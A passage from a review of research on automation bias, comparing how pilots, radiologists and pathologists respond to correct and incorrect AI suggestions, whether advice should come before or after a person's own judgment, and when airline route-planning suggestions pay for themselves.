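Four of the eight pilots with continuous hints chose Hanover even though their version never recommended an airport, probably because of the colouring. The runways at Berlin and some other airports were slightly wet, and the aid marked this in red. Pilots with no AI either remarked briefly that the wet runway was no problem or didn't mention it. Pilots with the coloured versions often agreed that it was no problem but still found the red hard to ignore. One accepted that the runway was fine but said that red "doesn't look so good" and gave this as a reason for looking at Hanover. Three of the eight pilots with hints looked specifically for airports without coloured warnings.

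A coloured warning reflects a judgment, because someone had to decide how wet a runway must be before the warning turns red. A pilot can know that this threshold is too strict for the situation and still give the wetness more weight than if it had been reported in plain text. This looks more like a distortion in how pilots weighed the evidence than anchoring, because they had no proposed plan to start from. With counts of four and one, the result may also be partly due to chance.

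The colouring makes the main result harder to interpret too. The recommendations version ranked the airports, recommended some of them and coloured their faults, while the no-AI version did none of these, so the comparison of six pilots with one measures their combined effect. Comparing recommendations with hints comes closer to isolating the effect of the recommendation, although the hints group also had the aid during normal flight. That comparison is six pilots against four, a difference chance would produce about 30 percent of the time.

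Pilots who asked were told that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. A pilot who chose Hanover might therefore have been following the airline's preference rather than the computer, which makes the choice easier to defend than the eastern route in Case 3.

The airline's preference for three airports was the same for all four groups, so it cannot by itself explain why they chose differently, but it could have strengthened the aid's effect. The aid ranked Hanover first and Düsseldorf third of the three, and it did not recommend Berlin, where seven of the eight pilots without AI went. A pilot who had already narrowed the choice to those three could have used the aid to choose among them. Fewer pilots might have followed the aid if it had recommended an airport that the airline had not named. Repeating the scenario with an airline that preferred only Berlin and Düsseldorf would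 test this.

### Combining the two flight studies

Case 3 and the Hamburg closure can be combined as an illustration because each had a group that saw no suggestion and a group that saw a poor one. In Case 3, four of ten pilots with an automatic suggestion took the poor eastern route, compared with one of ten without. In the Hamburg closure, the counts were six of eight with a suggestion and one of eight without.

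Simply adding the groups together would ignore the differences between the studies. A stratified exact test keeps them separate. It takes the five poor choices in Case 3 and the seven in the Hamburg closure as given, and asks how often chance would put at least ten of those 12 in the groups that saw a suggestion. If X is the number in the suggestion group in Case 3 and Y is the number in the Hamburg closure, this can happen in three ways:

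P(X = 5) × P(Y ≥ 5) + P(X = 4) × P(Y ≥ 6) + P(X = 3) × P(Y = 7)

≈ 0.0026 + 0.0027 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.006

Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to about 0.011. Either figure is much stronger evidence than the 0.15 from Case 3 alone.

The calculation assumes that pilots were randomly assigned to versions, and that flying between two growing storms and overlooking a crowded airport are the same kind of failure. Because it does not assume that the suggestion had an equally large effect in both studies, a small probability means only that the suggestion probably mattered in at least one of them, and the Hamburg closure provides most of the evidence. The calculation also leaves out the 26 pilots who used the intermediate versions, whose results were less clear.

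The two studies share weaknesses that combining them cannot correct. Both tested pilots alone, without the colleague who would normally sit beside them. Both presented the poor suggestion third, after two cases in which the computer's advice was acceptable. In both, the researchers chose the situation because they expected the tool to fail there. The combined result is therefore fairly good evidence that a poor suggestion can mislead professional pilots, but it does not show how often this happens on real flights.

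### Wrong advice can be worse than none

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied a more urgent decision, how pilots respond to icing. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display, which showed the pilot what to do about it.

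Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a loss of control, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot who treats one as the other can make the problem worse, so an aid that identifies the problem is very useful but dangerous if it is wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots handled icing better with either display when its information was accurate, but did worse than pilots with no aid when it was wrong. The harm was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

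The status display may have been safer because it left the pilot more to do. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to decide how to respond, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft is not behaving as it should, whereas a pilot who reads an instruction can carry it out at once. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues rated separately, the status display automates analysis, while the command display also automates the decision.

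The difference also appeared in a simulated command-and-control task, in which people matched military targets with units that could attack them. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported in 2007 that when a mostly reliable system made a mistake, accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only provided information. With a less reliable system, mistaken recommendations and mistaken information both reduced accuracy. Providing information instead of a recommendation therefore does not guarantee safety, as the red warnings in the diversion study also suggest.

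Air traffic controllers have yet another task, which is to notice when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected these conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Their performance got significantly worse with imperfect automation. It tended to be worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but that difference was marginal.

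### Radiologists with right and wrong suggestions

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers told them that an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

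| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS categories, so they would have given some of the wrong answers anyway, and the right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate these effects. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been correct 60 percent of the time without help, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered that rate by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20.

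A smaller study includes that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. For these cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it, an increase in errors of omission.

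In 14 other cases, the tool wrongly marked areas of healthy breasts as suspicious. With these marks, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21 percent to 39 percent. If readers had simply followed the computer, the marks should have caused more false alarms. The researchers suggested that readers may dismiss false marks.

Both results could also have occurred because readers became generally less willing to call women back for further tests when they had the tool, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Every reader worked without the tool first, so having seen the cases before could partly explain this change. The eye-tracking results fit the idea that readers looked less carefully at the cancers the tool had missed, but the differences were small. Readers fixated 0.44 times per second on those cases with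 the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6 percent seems too small to explain by itself why they caught barely half as many of the cancers.

### How often do pathologists abandon a correct judgment?

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues studied estimates instead of categories. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI system's figure on the screen. The figures came from a real system and were very accurate for about half of the images, but substantially wrong for many of the others.

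The AI helped on average. Without a time limit, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with the AI. But the decision that follows can depend on whether the estimate is above or below a threshold. The researchers used 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgments, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

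The researchers report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, and note that a review of other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent. This rate can't be compared directly with the six of eight pilots who chose Hanover, because it is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. The chance that an expert gives up a correct judgment when the AI contradicts it must be higher than 7 percent.

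However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. People asked to estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers. An expert who first said 27 percent might well say 23 the next time without any help. A third round, done without AI, would have shown how many experts cross the threshold on their own.

The same problem affects the weight the experts gave to the AI's advice. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimate and the expert's earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts appear to have been quite good at telling sound advice from poor advice, though some of the difference between these two weights is likely to be an artefact. An expert whose first estimate was unusually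 bad would probably have come closer to the truth on a second attempt anyway, and so closer to an accurate AI.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Experts changed a correct judgment to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. Their errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

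The experts did rely on the AI more when they were rushed. Their average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring under time pressure.

It could equally be good judgment. Without the AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points under the countdown. Someone whose own estimates have become less accurate should give more weight to advice. If the AI's typical error was the same as that of an unhurried expert, and their errors were independent, the best weight for its advice would rise from 0.50 to

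15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) ≈ 0.56

This increase of 0.06 matches the observed increase. The match may be a coincidence, because the AI's accuracy in this calculation is an assumption, but the calculation shows that greater reliance under pressure need not be a bias. Earlier studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues also disagree, with some finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others finding less.

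In the diversion study, time pressure affected how pilots searched. Zhang and colleagues found that pilots often considered only the first airport in the table during the medical emergency, but searched much more widely when Hamburg closed. The first airport was a good choice in the emergency. The poor recommendation came in the least urgent scenario, so the study can't show whether urgency would have led even more pilots to accept it.

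After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than pilots with no AI, but pilots with only the hints decided 99 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone did not clearly save time. The researchers think recommendations didn't save more time because pilots who had not prepared a plan of their own needed time to check the computer's.

### Are experts safer than novices?

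Experience seems to offer some protection, but not enough to rely on. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. They did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was right, so they were not ignoring the AI altogether.

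Among the pathology experts, those with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and found that reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. The difference between the least and most experienced would be about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years of experience, so the estimate for beginners is rough. Relying less on advice helps only when the advice is bad, and the AI improved the group's estimates overall.

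There is less evidence from aviation. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' flying hours and how well they did, but flying hours may be the wrong measure. In the icing study, wrong information impaired pilots' performance more when they had not met that type of icing before, which suggests that familiarity with the particular situation matters as well as general seniority. A captain with 20,000 hours may have dealt with hundreds of storms but never with the closure of a major airport an hour before landing. Tools are most likely to fail in unusual situations, where even a very senior pilot may have little relevant experience.

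### How far do results from medicine apply to planning?

A poor flight plan could be harder to reject than a poor diagnosis. Later tests can usually establish whether a mammogram shows a cancer, but there can be several good routes, and whether one is wise depends partly on weather that has not happened yet. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, whereas a pilot cannot tell by rereading a forecast whether two storms will merge. However, the pilot may be able to change the plan on the way, which could help.

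The tasks also involve different parts of planning. A radiologist choosing a BI-RADS category doesn't have to invent the alternatives, because the scale lists them. A pathologist who disagrees with a figure of 40 percent can settle on 30, but a pilot often can't compromise between two routes. These studies help show how people evaluate advice and how far they move towards it, but they reveal little about whether a suggestion keeps people from thinking of other plans.

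The percentages are even less likely to carry over to planning. The suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and the pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of its images. A planning tool that failed so often would soon be withdrawn. Dispatchers who see one bad route in several hundred may be less alert to it than radiologists who see several wrong suggestions in an afternoon, so the percentages from these experiments could just as easily be too low for planning as too high.

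The diversion study is closer to route planning, because its pilots had to weigh competing goals and foresee what other aircraft would do. But every group, including the one with no AI, saw a table listing the airports, so the pilots were unlikely to overlook an option such as Berlin, though they could still overlook a drawback of one such as Hanover. Professionals didn't build a plan from scratch in any of these later studies, as the sketching-only pilots had, so the 1990s experiments are still the most direct evidence on how a suggestion affects the plans professionals come up with themselves.

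## Does it matter whether the plan is shown before or after the person's own judgment?

Several experiments have found that people follow advice less if they see it only after thinking for themselves. But this applies to good advice as well as bad, so it is much less clear that they make better decisions. The 1994 experiment could not settle this, because no pilot had to commit to a route before seeing the computer's.

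### What a fair test needs

The best practical experiment gives each pilot many storms and randomizes whether the suggested route is on the map from the start or appears only after the pilot has drawn one. This is the closest practical substitute for testing each pilot on the same storm and suggested route both ways, which wouldn't work because the pilot would already know the storm the second time. The suggestions must include both good and bad routes, because if they were all bad, anything that made pilots ignore the computer would look like an improvement.

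Even this design changes more than the order. A pilot who has to draw a route first also spends longer with the map, records a choice and gets a second chance to decide, any of which could affect the result.

Researchers mostly use four arrangements, which measure different things.

| Arrangement | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | How good decisions are when the advice is there from the start | What the person would have decided alone |
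| Own answer first, then revision | How far advice moves an answer the person has already given | How the advice affects someone with no answer yet |
| Advice on request | Who asks for advice, and when | Whether people who ask differ from people who don't |
| Delayed advice | The effect of time alone with the problem | Whether people use that time to think |

When people make their own judgment before seeing the computer's, researchers call the arrangement a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, people made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. But an experiment in which everyone answers first can't show whether answering first matters.

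### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two arrangements in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise them.

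When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered before seeing it. The AI displayed a flag once its confidence reached 60 percent, so the researchers also looked for a jump in the radiologists' answers at that point. The jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI first and 11 for those who answered first. The second group hardly revised their answers, so most of their jump probably came from the findings themselves, and so the 13-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flag early.

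This effect came mostly from less serious findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups were almost the same, at 67 and 65 percent. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but it suggests that radiologists may judge more independently when a mistake would be dangerous.

Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those where they had disagreed with the AI.

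When people saw the AI's advice after making their own judgment, their revisions raised their agreement with the AI by only about 0.6 percentage points. They worked almost as if they had no AI, so this comparison of early and late advice is close to comparing advice with no advice.

Overall accuracy was 91 percent with the AI first and 90 percent with the radiologist first, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "no" every time would have scored 93 percent. The groups were also small, and five of the 24 radiologists selected did not finish.

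### Less overreliance or more underreliance?

Underreliance is the opposite of overreliance: rejecting advice when accepting it would have been better. A change in timing can reduce one and increase the other. For the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree, Fogliato and colleagues report these accuracies:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 96% | 62% |
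| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. These differences are within the margin of error, but they illustrate the trade-off. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, showing it first changes overall accuracy by

2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4 percentage points

Showing the AI's advice first leads to more correct answers than having people answer first if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and fewer if it is right less often. At exactly two thirds, the two orders do equally well.

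Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. If the AI is right 94 percent of the time, as it was across all findings in this experiment, showing its answer first produces fewer errors. But having people answer first would still be the better policy if the errors they make when the AI is wrong were more than about eight times as harmful as the errors they make when it is right. A route into a growing storm could easily be that much worse than a slightly longer detour.

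*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the same trade-off in a larger experiment on cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. The researchers asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

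Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for meals where the AI was right can be calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 72% | 8% | 56% |
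| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than with no AI. It apparently lowered that share by about five points when the AI was right, which happened three times as often. The overall scores were almost identical.

### Does committing to an answer protect it?

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among their three forcing designs, so people who answered first did not do significantly better than those who only waited. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, but the result suggests that time to think could help even if people don't have to state an answer first.

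In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested commitment more directly. They asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were probably guilty. A fictitious AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it.

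Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were correct before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, and only 32 were correct after seeing it. Of the 76 who saw that assessment first, 26 were correct when they confirmed or changed it, and 28 were correct in their final judgment. The difference between the groups' final answers, 43 percent correct against 37 percent, could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the AI was wrong on three cases. Of the people who judged first, 31 percent were correct on all three after seeing the AI's assessment, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the assessment first.

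The abstract nevertheless says that wrong advice does more harm when people receive it before judging. That conclusion rests on comparing people who had already seen the wrong advice with people who had not yet seen any. The comparison shows that seeing wrong advice affects people's judgment, but not that seeing it before judging does more harm than seeing it afterward.

Few people simply followed the AI. When it was wrong in the first experiment, only ten of the 74 people who judged the case before seeing its answer ended up agreeing with it, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. They seem to have compromised between their own view and the AI's, which was not unreasonable since it had been right twice before.

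### When people ignore good advice

People who already have an answer may stick with it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI's answer differed from a person's initial choice, people adopted it only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

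In 100 typical cases, the AI contradicted the person correctly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. People corrected about seven mistakes and introduced about three, a net gain of about four and a half. If they had switched to the AI's answer every time, they would have corrected 21 and introduced 13, a net gain of eight.

Commitment may not be the only reason people kept their original answers. Berger and colleagues found that a second person, working without the AI's advice, agreed with the correct AI in 71 percent of these disagreements. But the first person had already misjudged the case, and might have done so again even without recording an answer.

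Using a second person to settle disagreements was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but it required extra work in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The second person was also worse at rejecting the AI when it was wrong, doing so only 47 percent of the time.

### Experiments that point in opposite directions

Two experiments with medical tasks favour showing advice after the person's own judgment. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians diagnosed most accurately when AI advice followed their own diagnosis, less accurately when it came with the patient's information, and least accurately with no advice. Recordings of the physicians thinking aloud showed that those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and benefited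 more from good advice that contradicted them. Diagnosing first therefore improved their judgment instead of just reducing their reliance on the advice.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Using the AI for a later quality check improved results on measures based on the number of disturbances about four times as much as using it from the start. But timing had no significant overall effect on how well people identified individual disturbances.

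A trial with 70 US physicians tentatively suggests the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the physicians written cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored an average of 85 percent, and those who worked on the case first scored 82 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of working first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

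The AI scored nearly 90 percent by itself, so physicians usually had good reason to follow it. This fits the calculation from the radiology experiment that early advice is more valuable when the adviser is more accurate.

The two groups received different advice, however. In the second group, physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's answers moved closer to theirs despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem across several models. Asking people to answer first can therefore make the computer's second opinion less independent, unless it finishes its own analysis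 before it receives their answers.

There is also some evidence that early help benefits group work. In the online experiment in *It Depends on the Timing*, teams developing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. But the chatbot supplied facts the team needed rather than a finished plan. Early information may broaden a team's discussion, while an early recommendation would narrow it.

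### Placing a summary before the evidence

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. Half saw the summary first and half saw the reviews first. Both groups gave their own opinion equally often, rating each product after the description, after the first source and after the second.

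The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. So order can matter even when everyone gives the same number of judgments, although here the summary came before or after other evidence rather than a person's first opinion.

These figures show how far each source moved the rating when it appeared, not the final rating. Reviews moved people much more when they contradicted the summary, so reviews shown second may have undone much or all of the summary's extra influence. But this correction depends on people reading the reviews. Similarly, a pilot who accepts a suggested route without opening the weather map won't see the evidence that could correct it.

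Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. The AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only about 16 percent. An airline therefore can't learn how much a suggested route influences its dispatchers just by asking them.

### The cost of answering first

Answering first doesn't always take longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who did not follow the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent, and became statistically significant.

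Users tend to value advice less when it comes after their own judgment. The veterinary radiologists found the AI useful for 36 percent of images when they saw its answer first, but for only 17 percent when they answered first. With so few radiologists, that difference was not statistically significant. They also rated the AI lower for saving time when they answered first, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Many of the people scoring sleep recordings wanted the AI from the start, even though using it as a later check produced better counts.

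This preference may be reasonable, because someone who has finished a case gains little from advice that agrees with them and has to reopen the work if it disagrees. But it may also lead users to look for ways around a rule that requires them to answer first.

A dispatcher in a hurry could give a token answer, entering any permitted route just to unlock the computer's suggestion. The veterinary radiologists don't seem to have done this, since they identified about 83 percent of the findings that were present and later made few revisions. Their review of the AI's assessment was more often the token step, because they often spent little time on it after answering. An airline could check for token answers by comparing dispatchers' first routes with routes drawn by dispatchers who expect no suggestion.

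### Is it the order or the independent work?

Independent work seems to matter more than order alone. Physicians who diagnosed first looked at the patient's information more thoroughly, which could explain why they became better at judging advice. In the meal experiment, pausing seemed to help about as much as giving an answer. In the guilt experiments, answering correctly did not reliably protect people from later wrong advice.

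The product summaries suggest that order can still have some effect of its own. No experiment here completely separates the effect of order from the effect of how thoroughly people study the problem. An experiment that did would have one group of pilots study the weather without choosing a route, and a second group choose a route quickly without studying the weather, before either group saw the computer's plan. A third group would see the plan immediately but have to study the weather as thoroughly as the first group before accepting it. If the third group did as well as the first, the order would matter little. Suffel (2026), in *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, has proposed an experiment on the timing of advice and warnings about its accuracy, but has not yet reported results.

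Independent work may also matter in the long run, because people need practice to remain useful as a check on the AI. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models this mathematically. In one case, letting the AI lead scores 0.80. Adding independent human work scores 0.85 if people have practised working independently, but only 0.78 if they have practised by following the AI. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people, but they illustrate how a person's first judgment could lose its value if they rarely have to form one without the AI.

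### From single answers to whole plans

Most of these experiments involve answers that don't depend on each other, such as whether a finding is present on an X-ray. A radiologist can accept the AI's answer on one finding and reject it on the next. The legs of a route do depend on each other, so a pilot who rejects the second leg may have to replace every leg after it. The extra work of changing a plan could make people cling more to their own, or it could equally make them more willing to accept the computer's plan whole.

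Drawing a complete route first also takes much more work than choosing a label, and the planner's route may be poor. In the 1994 experiment, pilot S6 drew a poor route without any suggestion from the computer. If the computer had then shown him a better route, he might have dismissed it in favour of his own.

Without finishing a route, a planner could commit to a few decisions before seeing the computer's plan, such as which side of the storm to pass and how much distance to keep from it. That would preserve some independent thought, but none of these experiments tested this approach.

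Everett and colleagues' trial comes closest to planning, because physicians had to propose next steps as well as a diagnosis. Those who saw the AI first did better on the next steps. But each written case already contained the relevant facts. A pilot has to decide which facts to look for, and an early plan could influence that search.

*When Should AI Follow?* (2025) uses simulations to study work handed from a person to an AI or the reverse. Results were better when a capable person started and the AI extended the work than when the AI started, and the advantage grew with the quality of the person's contribution. If the same holds for route planning, a captain who understands the storm should usually plan first, while one who has forgotten to check the winds might do better starting from the computer's route.

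## Would people plan better without the suggestion?

On most flights, people would probably plan worse without the computer's suggestion. There are far more routes across a continent than anyone can draw and compare, so a person working alone often settles for one that is only adequate.

This happened even in Case 3 of the 1994 experiment, in which the computer's suggestion was poor. The sketching-only pilot who flew east around the whole storm system avoided the gap between the two severe storms, but used 24 percent more fuel than the reasonable western route needed. Reserve fuel is also a safety margin, so the eastern route wasn't simply the cautious choice.

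Dispatchers have even less time to search. Kwon writes in Aerospace America that each dispatcher at Alaska Airlines typically had about 20 flights to route. Pasha Saleh, the airline's director of flight operations strategy, says in Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to find one of the routes the software finds. At that rate, 20 flights would take at least ten hours.

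*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes a NASA trial of a tool that continuously searched for quicker ways around storms for flights already in the air. It alerted airline staff when a new route might save at least five minutes. In three months, staff accepted 71 of its routes, some with changes. They could also use the software to build new routes for flights it had not flagged, but they accepted only 11 of those. The results show that many good routes would have gone unnoticed without the alerts, but not that staff were poor at finding routes, because an alert also tells busy people where to look.

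### When do suggestions stop paying for themselves?

One argument against automatic suggestions is that people who do more of the planning themselves will notice unusual situations. Layton and colleagues replied that people make errors too, and that designers have to weigh those errors against the ones built into the tool. Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two.

Let s be the fuel that a suggestion saves on a routine flight, as a share of the flight's fuel. Let h be the increase in the chance of accepting a bad plan when the computer suggests one, and L the average cost of a bad plan, measured in whole flights' worth of fuel. If b is the share of flights on which the tool's brittleness produces a bad plan, suggestions pay for themselves as long as

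(1 − b) × s > b × h × L, or b < s / (s + hL)

Case 2 provides a value for s. Four in ten sketching-only pilots chose routes that used about 3 percent more fuel, and none of the pilots with an automatic suggestion did, so the average saving was 1.2 percent. Case 3 provides a value for h, because the automatic suggestion raised acceptance of the poor route by 30 percentage points. If a bad plan costs as much as one flight's fuel, the break-even point is

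0.012 / (0.012 + 0.30) ≈ 3.8 percent

If it costs ten times as much, the break-even point falls to about 0.4 percent, or one flight in 250. For a dispatcher with 20 flights a shift, that is one bad suggestion every 12 or 13 shifts.

Bad plans could easily cost, on average, as much as the fuel for ten flights each, even if most crews who fly one land safely. If one bad plan in 1,000 led to an accident that cost as much as the fuel for 10,000 flights, accidents alone would bring the average to the cost of ten flights' fuel.

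Each input comes from a group of ten pilots and one storm, so the results are only illustrative. The table shows how much the results change with other plausible inputs.

| Saving on a routine flight | Extra acceptance of a bad plan | Break-even if a bad plan costs one flight's fuel | Break-even if it costs ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 30 points | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 1.2% | 10 points | 10.7% | 1.2% |
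| 1.2% | 60 points | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.4% | 30 points | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The saving of 0.4 percent comes from Case 4, where four sketching-only pilots and two with an automatic suggestion took a southern route that used 2 percent more fuel. Even that figure may overstate the computer's benefit, since the southern route kept those pilots farther from the storm. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out time, and the southern routes in Case 2 also took eight minutes longer. It also leaves out the fuel that a suggestion might save in a brittle case. If the suggestion in Case 3 had prevented the 24 percent detour, the first break-even point would rise only from 3.8 to 4.2 percent.

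The experiment can't be used to estimate b, because the researchers chose Case 3 for its poor suggestion. Still, the calculation shows that an airline deciding whether to display suggestions needs to know how often they are dangerous, and may need to detect a rate well below 1 percent.

### How much do suggestions save on real flights?

The saving in Case 2 is larger than on an average flight because a storm blocked the route. Alaska Airlines' figures suggest a much smaller saving across a whole airline. The airline reports that Flyways saved more than 1.2 million gallons of fuel in one year, and it burned 750 million gallons a year before the pandemic, according to Fortune (2021), so the saving is roughly 0.16 percent. With that value for s and the same 30 points for h, the break-even point is 0.5 percent of flights if a bad plan wastes one flight's fuel and 0.05 percent if it wastes ten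 times as much.

Alaska also reports savings of 3 to 5 percent on flights longer than four hours. That figure presumably covers only flights on which dispatchers used a Flyways route, since otherwise the total would be much larger. Both figures depend on the airline's estimate of what its dispatchers would have done without the software.

NASA's trial allows a rough comparison. In *Dynamic Weather Routes*, McNally (2013) examined 34 days with severe storms and counted the tool as used on the 16 days when staff evaluated more than a fifth of the potential time savings it identified. Flights achieved 25 percent of the identified savings on those days and 15 percent on the other 18, when the savings came from the ordinary requests that pilots and dispatchers make anyway. But the days were not assigned at random, and staff with time to evaluate the tool's suggestions may also have had more time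 to arrange better routes without it.

Like Flyways, NASA's tool did not depend on showing its plan first, because it proposed changes to routes that dispatchers had already filed. The savings from both tools therefore support showing people a computer's routes, but not showing them those routes before they plan their own. For the same reason, the 30-point increase from Case 3 may overstate the harm these tools do, which would make the break-even points for Alaska too low.

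### What does an acceptance rate show?

According to World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first-of-its-kind partnership* (2021), Flyways found a possible improvement for 64 percent of mainline flights during Alaska's six-month trial, when the pandemic had greatly reduced flying. Dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its suggestions during the trial. In Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*, however, Saleh says they take the advice about half the time.

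Both figures could be correct, because an acceptance rate depends heavily on which suggestions it includes. McNally's figures for NASA's tool, from July 2012 to November 2013, show how much:

| What happened | Flights |
|---|---|
| The tool proposed a route | 6,112 |
| Staff evaluated the route | 1,361 |
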